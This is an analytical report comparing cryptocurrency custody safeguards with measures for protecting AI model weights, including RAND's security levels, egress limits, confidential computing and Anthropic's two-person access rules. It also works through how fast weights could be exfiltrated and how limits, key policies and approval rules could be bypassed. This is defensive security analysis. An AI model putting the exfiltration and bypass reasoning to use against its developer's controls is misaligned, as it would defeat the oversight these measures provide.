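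Coinbase's clients can also earn rewards by staking coins, which means committing them to help run a blockchain. The coins stay in what Coinbase's *Secure digital asset custody* calls Vault storage. Staking requires transactions signed with the offline keys. Coinbase says it writes these transactions itself and uses no outside company's interface, which removes the kind of supplier that the Bybit thieves exploited but means Coinbase has to keep its own drafting software secure.

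In its announcements to investors, BitGo says its services run from "regulated cold storage" but doesn't give the percentage of assets kept cold. Its three-wallet guide recommends that clients keep the "majority" of their assets cold, which could mean anything above half. Withdrawals from BitGo's cold storage pass through the connected software described above.

Fortune (2019) reported that the crypto exchange Gemini had launched a custody service that let clients trade instantly from cold storage. The research firm Sacra says Gemini keeps custody assets in hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices) in dispersed vaults, and that clients in effect borrow against them to trade. Presumably Gemini updates its own ownership records immediately and moves the coins later. If so, the key can stay offline while the client trades, but the client depends on Gemini's online records being correct.

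Keeping a key in cold storage also doesn't determine how many people can use it. In Fortune (2019), a Coinbase executive listed the idea that cold storage depends on one person among the misconceptions about custody. A firm could keep 98% of its assets in cold storage under the control of one employee, or of ten who all have to agree. Clients can learn from the published percentage in cold storage how much money an outside hacker can't reach directly, but little about the risk from staff or from a falsified transaction.

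### Limits, allowlists and delays

Custodians add three kinds of rule to slow down a thief who gets past the protections on the keys. A withdrawal limit caps the amount that can leave in a day. An address allowlist restricts payments to addresses the customer or custodian has already approved, usually with a wait before a new address becomes active. A time delay holds a payment for a set period so someone can cancel it.

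Coinbase's Vault gives the owner 48 hours to cancel a withdrawal and can require several people to approve one. *Coinbase Introduces Transfer Protections for Enhanced Security in Cryptocurrency Transactions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the exchange added optional delays, daily limits and approval by trusted contacts for ordinary customers in June 2026, partly to protect people whom criminals force to hand over their coins. Delays only help if someone notices the withdrawal in time to cancel it, so they may not protect a customer who gets no alert or whose email the thief controls.

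A limit enforced only in the custodian's software doesn't stop a thief who has copied the key, because the thief can sign a payment on another computer. Trail of Bits' *Safer cold storage on Ethereum* (2025) calls this the fatal flaw of traditional cold storage, in which whoever controls the keys controls everything. The security company recommends putting the rules in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the funds and checks every transaction. The contract could, for example, refuse to pay an unlisted address or delay every large payment, even if a thief has enough keys to sign. It needs careful design, because a bug could expose the funds and anyone who can change its rules can remove the protection.

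These rules can only slow the payment. With model weights, a developer can slow the theft of the file itself.

### Which copies of a model can go offline

A custodian can keep a cold wallet's key offline because it rarely uses the key, and each use needs only one short message in and one out. The copies of a model that serve customers are in constant use, so they need a permanent connection, although its bandwidth can be limited.

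Developers could keep other copies of the weights offline. Nobody needs constant access to backups, saved stages of a training run, or models the developer no longer serves, so the developer can encrypt these and store them much as a custodian stores a cold key. Training needs a lot of data coming in but little going out, so it could run on an isolated network. Research is harder to isolate because people constantly try new code on the weights.

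RAND makes roughly this division at SL5. It expects training, and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights, to happen on a completely isolated network. Copies that serve customers or staff would be kept in the locked hardware that RAND wants someone to develop. This hardware could run and adjust the model but not output the weights. RAND also says that information should rarely leave the isolated network, and only after several people have reviewed it, on storage media that can hold at most 1% of the weights.

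At SL3, making another copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and the system records it. For everyday work RAND offers three kinds of copy-resistant interface:

- Staff use only functions that the security team has reviewed, such as text in and text out. A function that returns a single weight fails the test, because someone could call it billions of times.
- Staff run any code they like on a protected server, but the server strictly limits how much data comes out.
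- Staff work freely on an isolated computer in a room where guards stop people from bringing in or taking out storage devices.

RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work, give full access to the weights and so meet none of these requirements. A developer would have to rebuild tools its researchers use every day, which may explain why this part of SL3 is hard to reach quickly.

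At SL4, every copy of the weights sits in a protected setup, either a single server or a whole data centre, with a few defined connections to the outside. Staff remove cameras and wireless parts from the machines and can seal the USB ports with glue. The hardware cap on outgoing data can be as simple as a low-capacity cable. The cap covers every connection, whereas the SL3 limit applies only to the protected server.

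### How long the theft of a large file takes

Sending a file of $S$ bytes over a connection of $r$ bits per second takes

$$t=\frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. A 2-terabyte model has 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, a speed that many home connections reach, sending it takes 160,000 seconds, or about 1.9 days. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 185 days. A 32-byte private key takes about a quarter of a millisecond at the slower speed, so no usable limit on outgoing data could protect it.

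Several things shorten the time. A thief may have $n$ channels, each with its own limit, may compress the file by a factor $c$, and may need only a fraction $f$ of it. The time becomes

$$t=\frac{8Sf}{c\,n\,r}$$

RAND warns that models still work fairly well when each weight is cut to 4 bits, which shrinks a file of 16-bit weights to a quarter of its size. It also suggests that part of a mixture-of-experts model, perhaps 25%, might give a thief dangerous capabilities. With both reductions and ten channels, the 185 days fall to just over one. Limiting the total across all channels removes the number of channels, $n$, from this calculation. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file's size.

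The calculation applies only if the thief uses the network. Two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a phone, and at a gigabyte per second an insider could copy them in about 33 minutes. The calculation also does not cover distillation, which does not move the weights. RAND expects that limits on outgoing data might become impractical if much smaller models become dangerous.

Limiting outgoing data is meant to give the developer time to notice a thief before the whole file is gone. The SolarWinds hackers went unnoticed for about 14 months. If a 2-terabyte model has a useful size of 200 gigabytes, stopping a thief with that much time requires a total limit below about 14 gigabytes a month, or about 44 kilobits per second. An ordinary office connection is thousands of times faster.

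### How strict RAND's limits are

RAND's example limits look quite different when applied to the same 2-terabyte model. The last column assumes a useful size of 200 gigabytes.

| RAND's example | Data out per year | Time for the whole file | Time for the useful part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, protected server, 1% of the weights a year | 20 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL3, 50 researchers with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 3.3 years | 4 months |
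| SL4, all connections, 5% of the weights a year | 100 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5, isolated network, 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 3.3 years | 4 months |

The two SL3 examples are inconsistent, since fifty full quotas come to 30 times the 1% limit. Quotas still work well against a thief who has taken over one researcher's account, because copying even the useful part at 1 gigabyte a month would take over 16 years, but they work badly against someone who controls the system that issues them. RAND also suggests a limit of 400 kilobytes per hour, which is about 111 bytes (nearly 900 bits) per second, although RAND describes it as about 100 bits per second. Even at that limit, a private key could be sent out in about 0.3 seconds.

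The SL5 limit allows more data out than the SL4 limit for any model smaller than 12 terabytes. This doesn't make SL5 weaker, because at SL5 several people have to check whatever leaves the isolated network. But the SL5 limit alone would not stop a patient thief who could hide weights in data that looked harmless to the reviewers.

The SL4 limit is slow enough to pass the 14-month test, but it would be hard to run a business under it. Five percent of 2 terabytes a year is about 3,200 bytes per second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is about 800 tokens per second, enough for about 40 people receiving 20 tokens per second each. Compressing the text would multiply that number several times, but a popular service has far more users. RAND allows several protected setups, and if the limit applies to each one separately, a developer could serve more customers by adding setups. A thief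 with access to several could then take a different part of the file from each.

RAND says that the 5% figure needs more research, and its experts disagreed sharply about limiting outgoing data. Some considered the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. Both views can be right for different copies of the weights. A research cluster that sends out charts and short summaries could probably work under a very low limit. For a public service, a developer would need a way to tell ordinary answers from stolen weights, so that it could restrict everything except the answers.

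### What AI developers disclose

Anthropic has given the fullest public account of such limits. When it adopted its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and "preliminary" limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold them. Its security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic said it expected to eventually lower these limits so far that a thief would struggle to take the weights before being caught, even after breaking into much of the company.

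Anthropic said that setting the limits also improved its ability to detect intruders, because it had to learn what data normally left its systems and why. This is plausible, since a company has to know its usual traffic to recognize unusual traffic.

The standard's target was modest compared with SL4. Anthropic's full report on the standard says that its measures protect weights against non-state attackers, and the company's policy at the time used the same test. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but in February 2026 it still enforced the limit in its network rather than in hardware. An attacker who takes over the network's controls could raise a software limit, but would have to reach the cable itself to change a hardware one.

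Anthropic's 2025 announcement doesn't give the speed of the limit, the size of its models or the number of copies, so outsiders can't work out how long it would take to steal the weights. Developers have some reason to keep the exact figures private, because a thief who knew the threshold could stay just below it. They could still publish an upper bound, such as a promise that less than 5% of the weights' size leaves in a year, along with the share of copies it covers. That would be of little use to a thief and would let outsiders compare developers, much as Coinbase's 98% lets them compare custodians.

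## Hardware that uses a secret without revealing it

A private key is so short that limiting outgoing data cannot stop it from leaking. Custodians can lock it inside a device that signs with the key but never releases it. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and proves which code is running before decryption keys are released. Both technologies make a secret hard to copy, but someone who can send approved requests can still misuse it.

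### How a hardware security module works

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant computer that holds keys and calculates with them. In a data centre it is usually a card inside a server or a box in a rack. A custodian would typically use one like this:

1. An administrator tells the HSM to create a key. The device picks the random number inside its own casing and outputs only the public key, from which the custodian derives an address.
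2. To make a payment, one of the custodian's programs logs in to the HSM, names the key and sends the transaction or its hash.
3. The HSM checks the request against its access policy, a list of who may do what with which key.
4. If the policy allows the request, the HSM returns a signature. The key stays inside.

The better HSMs erase their keys when sensors detect an opened cover, a drill or an abnormal voltage. The custodian can restore the keys from a backup, but a thief is left with a device that no longer holds them. The backup is usually an encrypted copy that only another HSM can load, so "the key never leaves the device" normally means that it never leaves in readable form.

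### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Few custodians could test such a device themselves, so they look for a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for hardware and software that encrypts or signs. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the certification programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), the manufacturer submits the product to an accredited laboratory, which tests it against a list of requirements. The two agencies review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate. The programme treats uncertified encryption as providing no protection, and US federal agencies must use certified products, but private firms can choose whether to.

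The standard has four levels and covers 11 areas, including logins, software and physical security. The physical requirements, as atsec (2019), a company that tests such products, summarises them, are roughly these:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | An opaque cover, and visible evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating that resists probing, and a response when someone opens a cover or door |
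| 4 | An envelope that detects tampering and triggers a response, plus protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

Level 2 helps only if someone inspects the device afterwards. From Level 3, the device reacts by itself.

Under NIST's sample wording, an HSM's certificate may apply only if the buyer has fitted the tamper-evident seals and set up the device as its security policy describes. The same device may run at Level 2, where users log in by role, or at Level 3, where each person has their own login. A custodian that owns a Level 3 HSM may therefore not be running it at Level 3.

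Certificates also expire in effect, and NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving those under FIPS 140-2 to a historical list. A custodian that still advertises one after that date is relying on a superseded standard, though the move itself does not make an HSM less secure.

The laboratory also examines how a device generates random numbers, so it might catch a fault like the one in the COLDCARD wallets. It does not examine the custodian's access policy, which the custodian writes after buying the device. An HSM can therefore sign a fraudulent payment for a properly logged-in user while working as certified.

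### How hardware wallets differ

A hardware wallet is a pocket-sized device that, like an HSM, creates a key and signs with it internally. The main difference is that a person operates it. The owner uses a small screen and buttons to check and confirm each transaction before the device signs it. An HSM takes requests from programs, often thousands per second, and nobody reads them individually.

Hardware wallets usually have a weaker backup than HSMs. During setup, a wallet shows its owner a list of words from which any compatible wallet can recreate the keys. Anyone who reads or photographs the list can take the keys without touching the device. An attacker who steals a wallet can also work on it in a laboratory for as long as they like, while an HSM sits in a guarded room. RAND's examples of physical attacks include a lesson by the wallet maker Ledger on attacking a chip with a laser.

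### Copying a secret and misusing it

Many programs send an HSM only the transaction's hash, which is all it needs to produce a signature. An HSM that receives only hashes can check who is asking and count the requests, but it cannot enforce a rule such as "no more than $1 million a day, and only to approved addresses", because the hash doesn't reveal the amount or the recipient. To enforce that rule, the HSM has to receive the whole transaction, read the amount and address, and calculate the hash itself. The custodian then has to write code that runs inside the HSM and keep it free of bugs. If the payment rules run on an ordinary server instead, whoever takes over that server can request any signature.

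A hardware security module (HSM) with no rule on amounts does little to protect a hot wallet from a thief who controls the server that requests signatures, since one signature can empty the address. The HSM still helps if the thief is slow, because the custodian can end the thief's access by cutting off the server, whereas a copied key works until the custodian has moved the money. A threshold signature, which several machines produce jointly from shares of a key, has the same weakness if all the machines receive the same false transaction.

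The owner of a hardware wallet can notice a false transaction if the device's screen shows it. For a simple payment, the wallet can display the address and the amount. A call to a smart contract is harder to display because it contains a code for the function and a string of encoded values. If the wallet cannot translate these, it shows the raw string or a hash, and the owner has to approve the transaction without seeing its effect on the device, which is called blind signing. The owner then relies on the description on a connected computer, which an attacker may control. The Bybit thieves got valid signatures this way without having any of the keys.

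A signer can compute the hash of the intended transaction on a separate computer and compare it with the hash shown on the wallet. This works only if the signer doesn't copy the payment details from the compromised screen, which would produce a matching hash for the wrong transaction, but gets them from a source that is independent of it.

The equivalent for an AI developer is an outsider who obtains a working login to a model, as some people did in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The outsider does not need the weights, because even perfectly locked hardware is designed to answer requests. RAND accepts that its proposed locked devices do not protect against abuse of a legitimate interface, so it relies on other measures. At SL3, these include automatically blocking requests that try to bypass a model's refusals, seek dangerous content or gather answers to train an imitation.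 The monitoring combines each user's requests over many sessions and looks for patterns across users, since an attacker might open hundreds of accounts.

The outsider can still do less than a thief with the weights, because the developer can log the outsider's requests and close the account. The outsider also cannot train the model to stop refusing requests, unless the service offers fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Some harm may be permanent, since nobody can take back a working exploit once the model has written it, but harm accumulates with use, so quick detection limits it.

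Hardware that prevents copying is more valuable to an AI developer than to a custodian because it protects the developer from its worst outcome, a permanent copy of its model weights outside its control. The owner of a single crypto address can lose as much from one fraudulent signature as from a stolen key. Yet custodians can buy such hardware off the shelf, while no full equivalent is available yet to AI developers.

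### Why a signature hides the key

Bitcoin uses two kinds of signature. In the simpler one, the Schnorr signature, the device picks a fresh random number $k$ for each transaction and calculates

$$s = k + e\,d \pmod n$$

Here $d$ is the private key, $e$ is a number that depends on the transaction, and $n$ is a fixed large number. Everyone can see $s$ and $e$. For every possible key $d$ there is some $k$ that makes the equation true, so the equation alone does not narrow down the key. The signature also includes a public value calculated from $k$, but finding $k$ from that value is as hard as finding a private key from a public one.

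The secrecy depends on never using the same $k$ twice. If a faulty device does so, anyone can subtract one signature from the other and solve for the key:

$$d = \frac{s_1-s_2}{e_1-e_2} \pmod n$$

An HSM or wallet of this kind needs good random numbers every time it signs, as well as when it creates the key.

Nobody designed neural networks to hide their weights in this way. One layer of a model essentially multiplies a list of numbers $x$ by a table of weights $W$ to get $y=Wx$. If an interface returned $y$ for any $x$, a thief could send a list with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere and get back the first column of $W$. A table with 10,000 columns would take 10,000 requests. A public service returns only the text that comes out after many layers, which makes extraction far harder, but there is no guarantee comparable to the one for signatures. Researchers need more access than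 a public service gives, and RAND warns that an engineer who can run a model with any loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) can easily extract the weights.

The size of AI models is the other obstacle. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate with data without decrypting it, is not yet practical at this scale, so the weights of a 2-terabyte model would have to be held decrypted on at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The protected area therefore has to include all those chips, the ordinary processors that send them data and the links between them.

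### Confidential computing step by step

The central part of the technology is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a walled-off part of a computer whose memory even the computer's own operating system cannot read. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights reach it in this way:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. A key management service holds the key that unlocks it.
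2. A machine starts an enclave containing a program that loads and runs models. The hardware calculates a hash of the program, called a measurement.
3. The enclave sends the key service an attestation document, which contains the measurement and a new public key. The hardware signs the document.
4. The key service checks the signature and confirms that the measurement belongs to an approved program. It then encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key, so that only this enclave can open it.
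5. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips. On NVIDIA's chips they travel over an encrypted link, and the chip releases the keys for this link only after its own attestation has passed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).
6. The model runs, and only its answers leave the enclave.

So a developer can use a cloud company's machines without giving that company the weights. The developer has to trust the chip makers instead, because the whole arrangement relies on their signatures.

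The design also makes decryption depend on permission under the key service's policy instead of on "knowing the key", as Pattern Labs and Anthropic put it. This creates the same weak point as in an HSM. An attacker who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account could edit the policy to give themselves permission, then decrypt the stored weights without breaking into an enclave. This is worse for weights than for coins, because the attacker leaves with the secret itself.

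A developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machines or inside the enclave. For SL4, RAND wants the enclave to generate the key and be the only place that stores it, which is awkward in practice because some current enclaves lose everything in their memory when they stop. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when an enclave has to load the weights. This resembles a cold wallet, and it works because the key, unlike the weights, is small and rarely needed.

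Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If a developer finds a flaw in an old version and forgets to withdraw approval for that version, an attacker can run it, pass the check and exploit the flaw. An attacker who breaks into the computers that build the program can also get malicious code approved. To guard against this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that several parties build the program from the same source code and check that the results are identical. The design protects only finished models in use, so an attacker could still steal an unencrypted copy left over from training.

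### How well current chips protect weights

Confidential computing was available on ordinary processors first and did not extend to AI chips until 2023, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal blog post by elsiejang1. NVIDIA's H100 was the first widely used AI chip with the feature. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its memory or its direct links to other H100s, so data moving between chips has to go through the host computer to stay protected. The unencrypted links are a serious gap for a model that needs dozens of chips.

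NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links. Published accounts disagree on whether it also encrypts its memory. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, it does. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on making weights harder to steal from a chip's memory, describes both generations as holding the weights there unencrypted behind access controls, because encrypting every read would slow the chip too much. Outsiders have trouble settling such questions. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's system by outside researchers, found that NVIDIA leaves many technical details undefined and keeps most of the relevant parts closed.

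SL4 on RAND's scale calls for an enclave that resists physical attacks, and RAND noted in 2024 that AI chips' enclaves did not. Reading the memory directly would be difficult because it sits in the same package as the processor, but RAND assumes SL4 attackers have about 100 people and a year. It is unclear whether Blackwell meets the SL4 condition.

Protection on the AI chip also depends on the processor next to it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) explains that the H100 needs a trusted processor from a maker such as Intel or AMD to secure the system end to end. RAND says researchers keep finding processor flaws like Spectre and Meltdown, which leak protected data through side effects of running instructions before they are known to be needed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list further risks, such as bugs in the chips' built-in software and the theft of a key that signs attestation documents.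 With that signing key, an attacker could make an ordinary computer pass as a genuine enclave, and the key service would send it the key to the weights.

This protection also slows the model down. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two small open models on a single H100 and found a delay that users would notice and a steady loss of capacity. *When Agents Handle Secrets* cites measurements close to normal speed under the right conditions. A developer can't estimate its own slowdown from either result, because a test on one chip is a poor guide to a terabyte-sized model spread over dozens.

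### RAND's locked device for weights

For SL5, RAND proposes going further and building HSM variants for machine learning. Both the weights and the key that decrypts them would exist only inside the protected hardware. Hardware, rather than software, would limit the device to running and fine-tuning the model, so a flaw in approved software would not be enough to get the weights out. A developer that trained a model on an isolated network would load it into these devices there, and no other storage device could leave that network.

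RAND bases the idea on the way organisations guard the master keys behind website certificates, and considers it far more robust than its other proposals, partly because it seems less vulnerable to setup mistakes. It asks for an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but the standard stops at Level 4. NIST's *FIPS 140-3, Revised Draft Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009) mentions an earlier draft with five levels, but none with six. RAND probably meant the strongest protection available, and it advises developers to consult national security agencies because the standard may not be enough.

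In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and left several questions open. A popular service needs to add copies of a model quickly, so the devices would need a safe way to pass the weights to each other. Training across many chips requires them to exchange updates constantly, and researchers want to change a model's structure and loss function. Supporting each of these needs would make the device more useful, but would also add a kind of request that an attacker could abuse.

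### What companies have deployed or announced

By September 2025, cloud customers could rent H100s with confidential computing from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, but no cloud company offered it on Blackwell yet, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. By August 2026, researchers were measuring its performance on Blackwell systems with several linked chips.

In May 2024, OpenAI published six proposals for securing AI infrastructure, as additions to existing security controls. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* lists trusted computing for AI chips first. Developers would be able to verify each chip cryptographically, and the weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI's own research systems used key management services for passwords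 and similar secrets, which is standard practice and much less than OpenAI had proposed.

OpenAI's later statements show continued interest. The duties in its job advert *Hardware Platform Security Architect* include aligning new hardware with the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". According to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, has called for secure execution paths in processors and AI chips. Neither is evidence that OpenAI protects its weights this way today. Anthropic's reference design likewise explains how to build such a system but does not report that Claude runs on one.

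Some companies use confidential computing for AI at scale, mainly so that people can send private data to a model without the host being able to read it. The model's weights gain protection as a side effect. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, names Apple, Google and Meta as running such systems and includes a guess that OpenAI and Anthropic are building them. elsiejang1 writes that security comes down to "the least secure chip and data center in the deployment footprint", so a developer that spreads one model over several makers' chips would need confidential computing to work on all of them.

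## Requiring several people to approve

A locked device signs whatever an authorised user sends it, so a custodian that relies on one user can lose everything if that person is deceived or dishonest. Custodians therefore divide the power to sign among several people or machines, usually under a k-of-n rule, where any k of the n participants can sign but fewer cannot. Multisignature, secret sharing and threshold signatures all implement this rule, but each has a different weak point. AI developers apply a simpler version to model weights, in which a second employee must approve a colleague's access.

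### Multisignature

With multisignature, each of several people holds a complete private key, and the blockchain checks that enough of them have signed. On Bitcoin, the required number is built into the address, and the computers that check transactions reject any with too few valid signatures. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a thief needs three keys, while the custodian can lose two and still move the money. The signers never combine their keys, so they can work in different cities on devices from different makers. The ledger normally records which keys signed, which helps investigators.

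Ethereum's ordinary addresses have no such rule, so custodians there use a smart contract to count signatures. BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) explains how this works in Safe, the wallet software Bybit used. Each wallet is a small contract that stores the number of signatures it needs, which was three for Bybit, and the address of a separate contract containing the program that checks signatures and makes payments. An approved transaction can overwrite that address. Bybit's signers approved one that did so, believing it was legitimate, and the new program didn't check signatures.

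The three-signature rule therefore stopped protecting Bybit's money when three people unknowingly approved its removal. BlockSec suggests a time delay, an extra confirmation or an independent guardian for changes to a wallet's code. A delay would cause little disruption, because a custodian rarely needs to replace that code and almost never needs to do so within minutes.

### Secret sharing

The random curve that splits a backup key among vaults is an example of a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a general k-of-n rule, the curve is a polynomial of degree $k-1$ whose constant term is the secret $s$:

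$$f(x)=s+a_1x+a_2x^2+\dots+a_{k-1}x^{k-1} \pmod p$$

Here $p$ is a prime number larger than $s$, and $a_1$ to $a_{k-1}$ are random. Participant 1 receives $f(1)$, participant 2 receives $f(2)$, and so on. Any $k$ participants can calculate the secret directly from their points:

$$s=\sum_i \lambda_i f(i) \pmod p, \qquad \lambda_i=\prod_{j\neq i}\frac{j}{j-i}$$

The sum and the product run over the $k$ participants who take part.

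In a small 2-of-3 example, $p=13$, the secret is 7 and the random number is 5, so $f(x)=7+5x$. The three shares are 12, 4 and 9. If participants 1 and 2 combine their shares, their multipliers are 2 and −1, and they calculate 2×12 − 4 = 20. Dividing 20 by 13 leaves a remainder of 7, which is the secret.

Participant 1 knows only that $f(1)=12$. For each of the 13 possible secrets, exactly one value of the random number fits that share, so every secret remains equally likely. Any $k-1$ shares under a k-of-n rule also leave every secret equally likely. A faster computer would not help the thief, because this secrecy doesn't depend on a calculation being difficult.

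Secret sharing is vulnerable on the computer that creates and splits the key and on the one where the holders put it back together. Each has the whole key for a moment, so a thief who controls either computer then needs no shares. Secret sharing therefore suits backups, which a custodian hopes never to use, better than keys that sign every day. A holder can also spoil the result by handing in a false share, and in the basic scheme the others cannot tell who did it. Extended versions let the holders check each other's shares.

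### Threshold signatures

A threshold signature uses the same shares without ever rebuilding the key. A Schnorr signature is essentially a fresh random number plus $e\,d$. Because the private key $d$ is a weighted sum of the shares $d_i$, several machines can each calculate a part:

$$z_i=r_i+e\,\lambda_i d_i, \qquad \sum_i z_i = r+e\,d$$

Each machine chooses its own random number $r_i$, and these add up to $r$. The arithmetic is again modulo a large number. Adding the machines' partial signatures gives an ordinary signature, which looks the same on the blockchain as one produced by a single machine. Real protocols add steps that stop a dishonest machine from choosing its random number after seeing what the others sent.

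The machines can also create the key jointly. Each one generates a random polynomial, sends every other machine one point on it, and adds up the points it receives. No machine ever calculates the private key, which is the sum of all the polynomials' constant terms. This avoids the riskiest moment of a key ceremony, when the whole key exists in one place.

The machines can also refresh their shares by adding new random polynomials whose constant term is zero. The key and the address stay the same, but the new shares can't be combined with the old ones. If the machines erase the old shares, a thief has to steal $k$ shares between one refresh and the next. With multisignature, replacing a signer usually requires a blockchain transaction.

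The drawback is that the blockchain no longer enforces the rule. It receives one valid signature and cannot check whether the required number of machines took part, so the custodian relies on the machines' software to enforce the rule and on its own logs to find out who approved what. If all the machines run the same program, a bug or a malicious update could expose every share.

| Method | What enforces the k-of-n rule | Where the whole key exists | One failure that defeats it |
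|---|---|---|---|
| Multisignature | The blockchain | Each signer has a separate whole key | A flaw in the wallet contract, or an approved change to its code |
| Secret sharing | Arithmetic, until someone rebuilds the key | On the computer that creates or rebuilds it | Control of that computer |
| Threshold signature | Software on the signing machines | Nowhere, if the machines created it jointly | A bug or malicious update that reaches all the machines |

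Custodians can combine these methods, for example by using multisignature with each key split into backup shares. No combination helps if all the participants approve the same false transaction.

### Rules on top of the signatures

A k-of-n rule requires the same number of approvals for a payment of $100 as for one of $100 million. Many custodians add a policy engine, a program that checks each proposed payment against the firm's rules before anyone signs. The rules might let two operators approve payments of up to $1 million to a listed address, require an executive's approval for anything larger, and stop people from approving their own requests.

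A policy engine on an ordinary server, like payment rules kept outside an HSM, fails if someone takes over that server. If there are several signing machines, each can run its own copy of the engine, so a thief has to defeat the check on $k$ of them.

Someone also has to be able to change the rules. If one administrator can raise the $1 million limit or add an address to the list, a thief needs only that administrator's login to bypass a 3-of-5 rule. Changing a rule should require at least as many approvals as the largest payment the rule could allow.

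### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose a wallet has a 3-of-5 rule and each signer has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets three or more is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.05)^i(0.95)^{5-i}\approx 0.12\%$$

A 2% chance of a common-cause failure, such as a false transaction on a screen all the approvers use, would raise the total to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1%. That is about 18 times as high as before, and roughly 95% of it comes from the shared event. The probabilities are invented, but the pattern is the same as for RAND's security layers.

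| Rule | Signers independent | With a 2% shared event |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 2.0% |

Going from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 signers removes nearly all the independent risk but barely reduces the total risk. Keeping five signers and halving the chance of the shared event lowers the total to 1.1%. Money is therefore better spent on making signers more independent than on adding more of them, at least beyond the first few.

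Signers have to use independent devices, software and information. Devices from different makers protect against a flaw in one maker's chip or firmware, and different programs for decoding transactions protect against a bug or malicious update in one of them. Independent information is the easiest to overlook. If five people use five brands of wallet but read the payment details from the same web page, they provide little more protection than one signer, because whoever controls the page controls what all five believe they are approving.

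Under a k-of-n rule, signers can share some components, as long as no single component is used by $k$ or more of them. With 3-of-5, at most two signers may share a type of device or a source of information, so the custodian needs at least three of each. Staff then have to learn and maintain several systems, and legitimate payments will sometimes stall because two programs display the same transaction differently.

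When a payment needs three of five signatures, a thief who can approach all five signers needs only the three least careful ones. One careful signer can't block the payment by refusing to sign, because it fails only if three refuse. Any signer who spots something odd should therefore be able to stop the payment.

### A second person at AI developers

AI developers use a weaker form of joint approval. The blockchain or the cryptography enforces the rule that two signatures are needed to release coins, whereas the developer's own access-control system enforces the rule that two employees must approve access to model weights, and an administrator of that system may be able to bypass it.

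For SL3, RAND asks that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the approval, for example through a "force submit" button, direct access to the files, or a software flaw. It also wants all access to weights, and to the code that guards them, to expire unless staff renew it. Security staff would review sensitive actions before they take effect, even though this may cause significant delays.

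Anthropic has described its version in the most detail. Its July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*, recommended a design in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems and staff must give a coworker a business reason when asking for temporary access. The company argued that large technology firms already used this pattern widely and that small AI developers had the resources to use it too.

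By May 2025 Anthropic had automated its two-person rule for access to model weights, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. In February 2026 Anthropic still listed the rule among its main controls, with part of the description redacted, and added that staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

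Anthropic requires extra reviews of some code changes to the repositories that hold weights and security systems. Each change carries a cryptographic signature, and named teams are responsible for the most critical parts. The company also uses Claude to help review routine changes, mainly to less sensitive files. This saves time, but if Claude also wrote the change, the two approvals are not independent and may miss the same mistake, as can happen when two signers of a crypto transaction read the same screen.

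Anthropic planned to work on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some existed in May 2025. The company did not describe them or say whether any applied to the two-person rule. Partners that host its models must have their own approval controls and code review by several people, so the rule that protects a copy of the weights on a partner's machines may be one that Anthropic does not run.

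### How many people can reach the weights

A two-person rule is weaker than it sounds if a large group can approve each other's requests, because the thief can choose any two of them. If each of $n$ people has a chance $p$ of being compromised, the chance that at least two are is

$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

For small $p$ this is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)p^2$, so doubling the group about quadruples the risk. The table gives the risk for several group sizes, including RAND's SL3 limits of 20, 50 and 100 people for different kinds of access.

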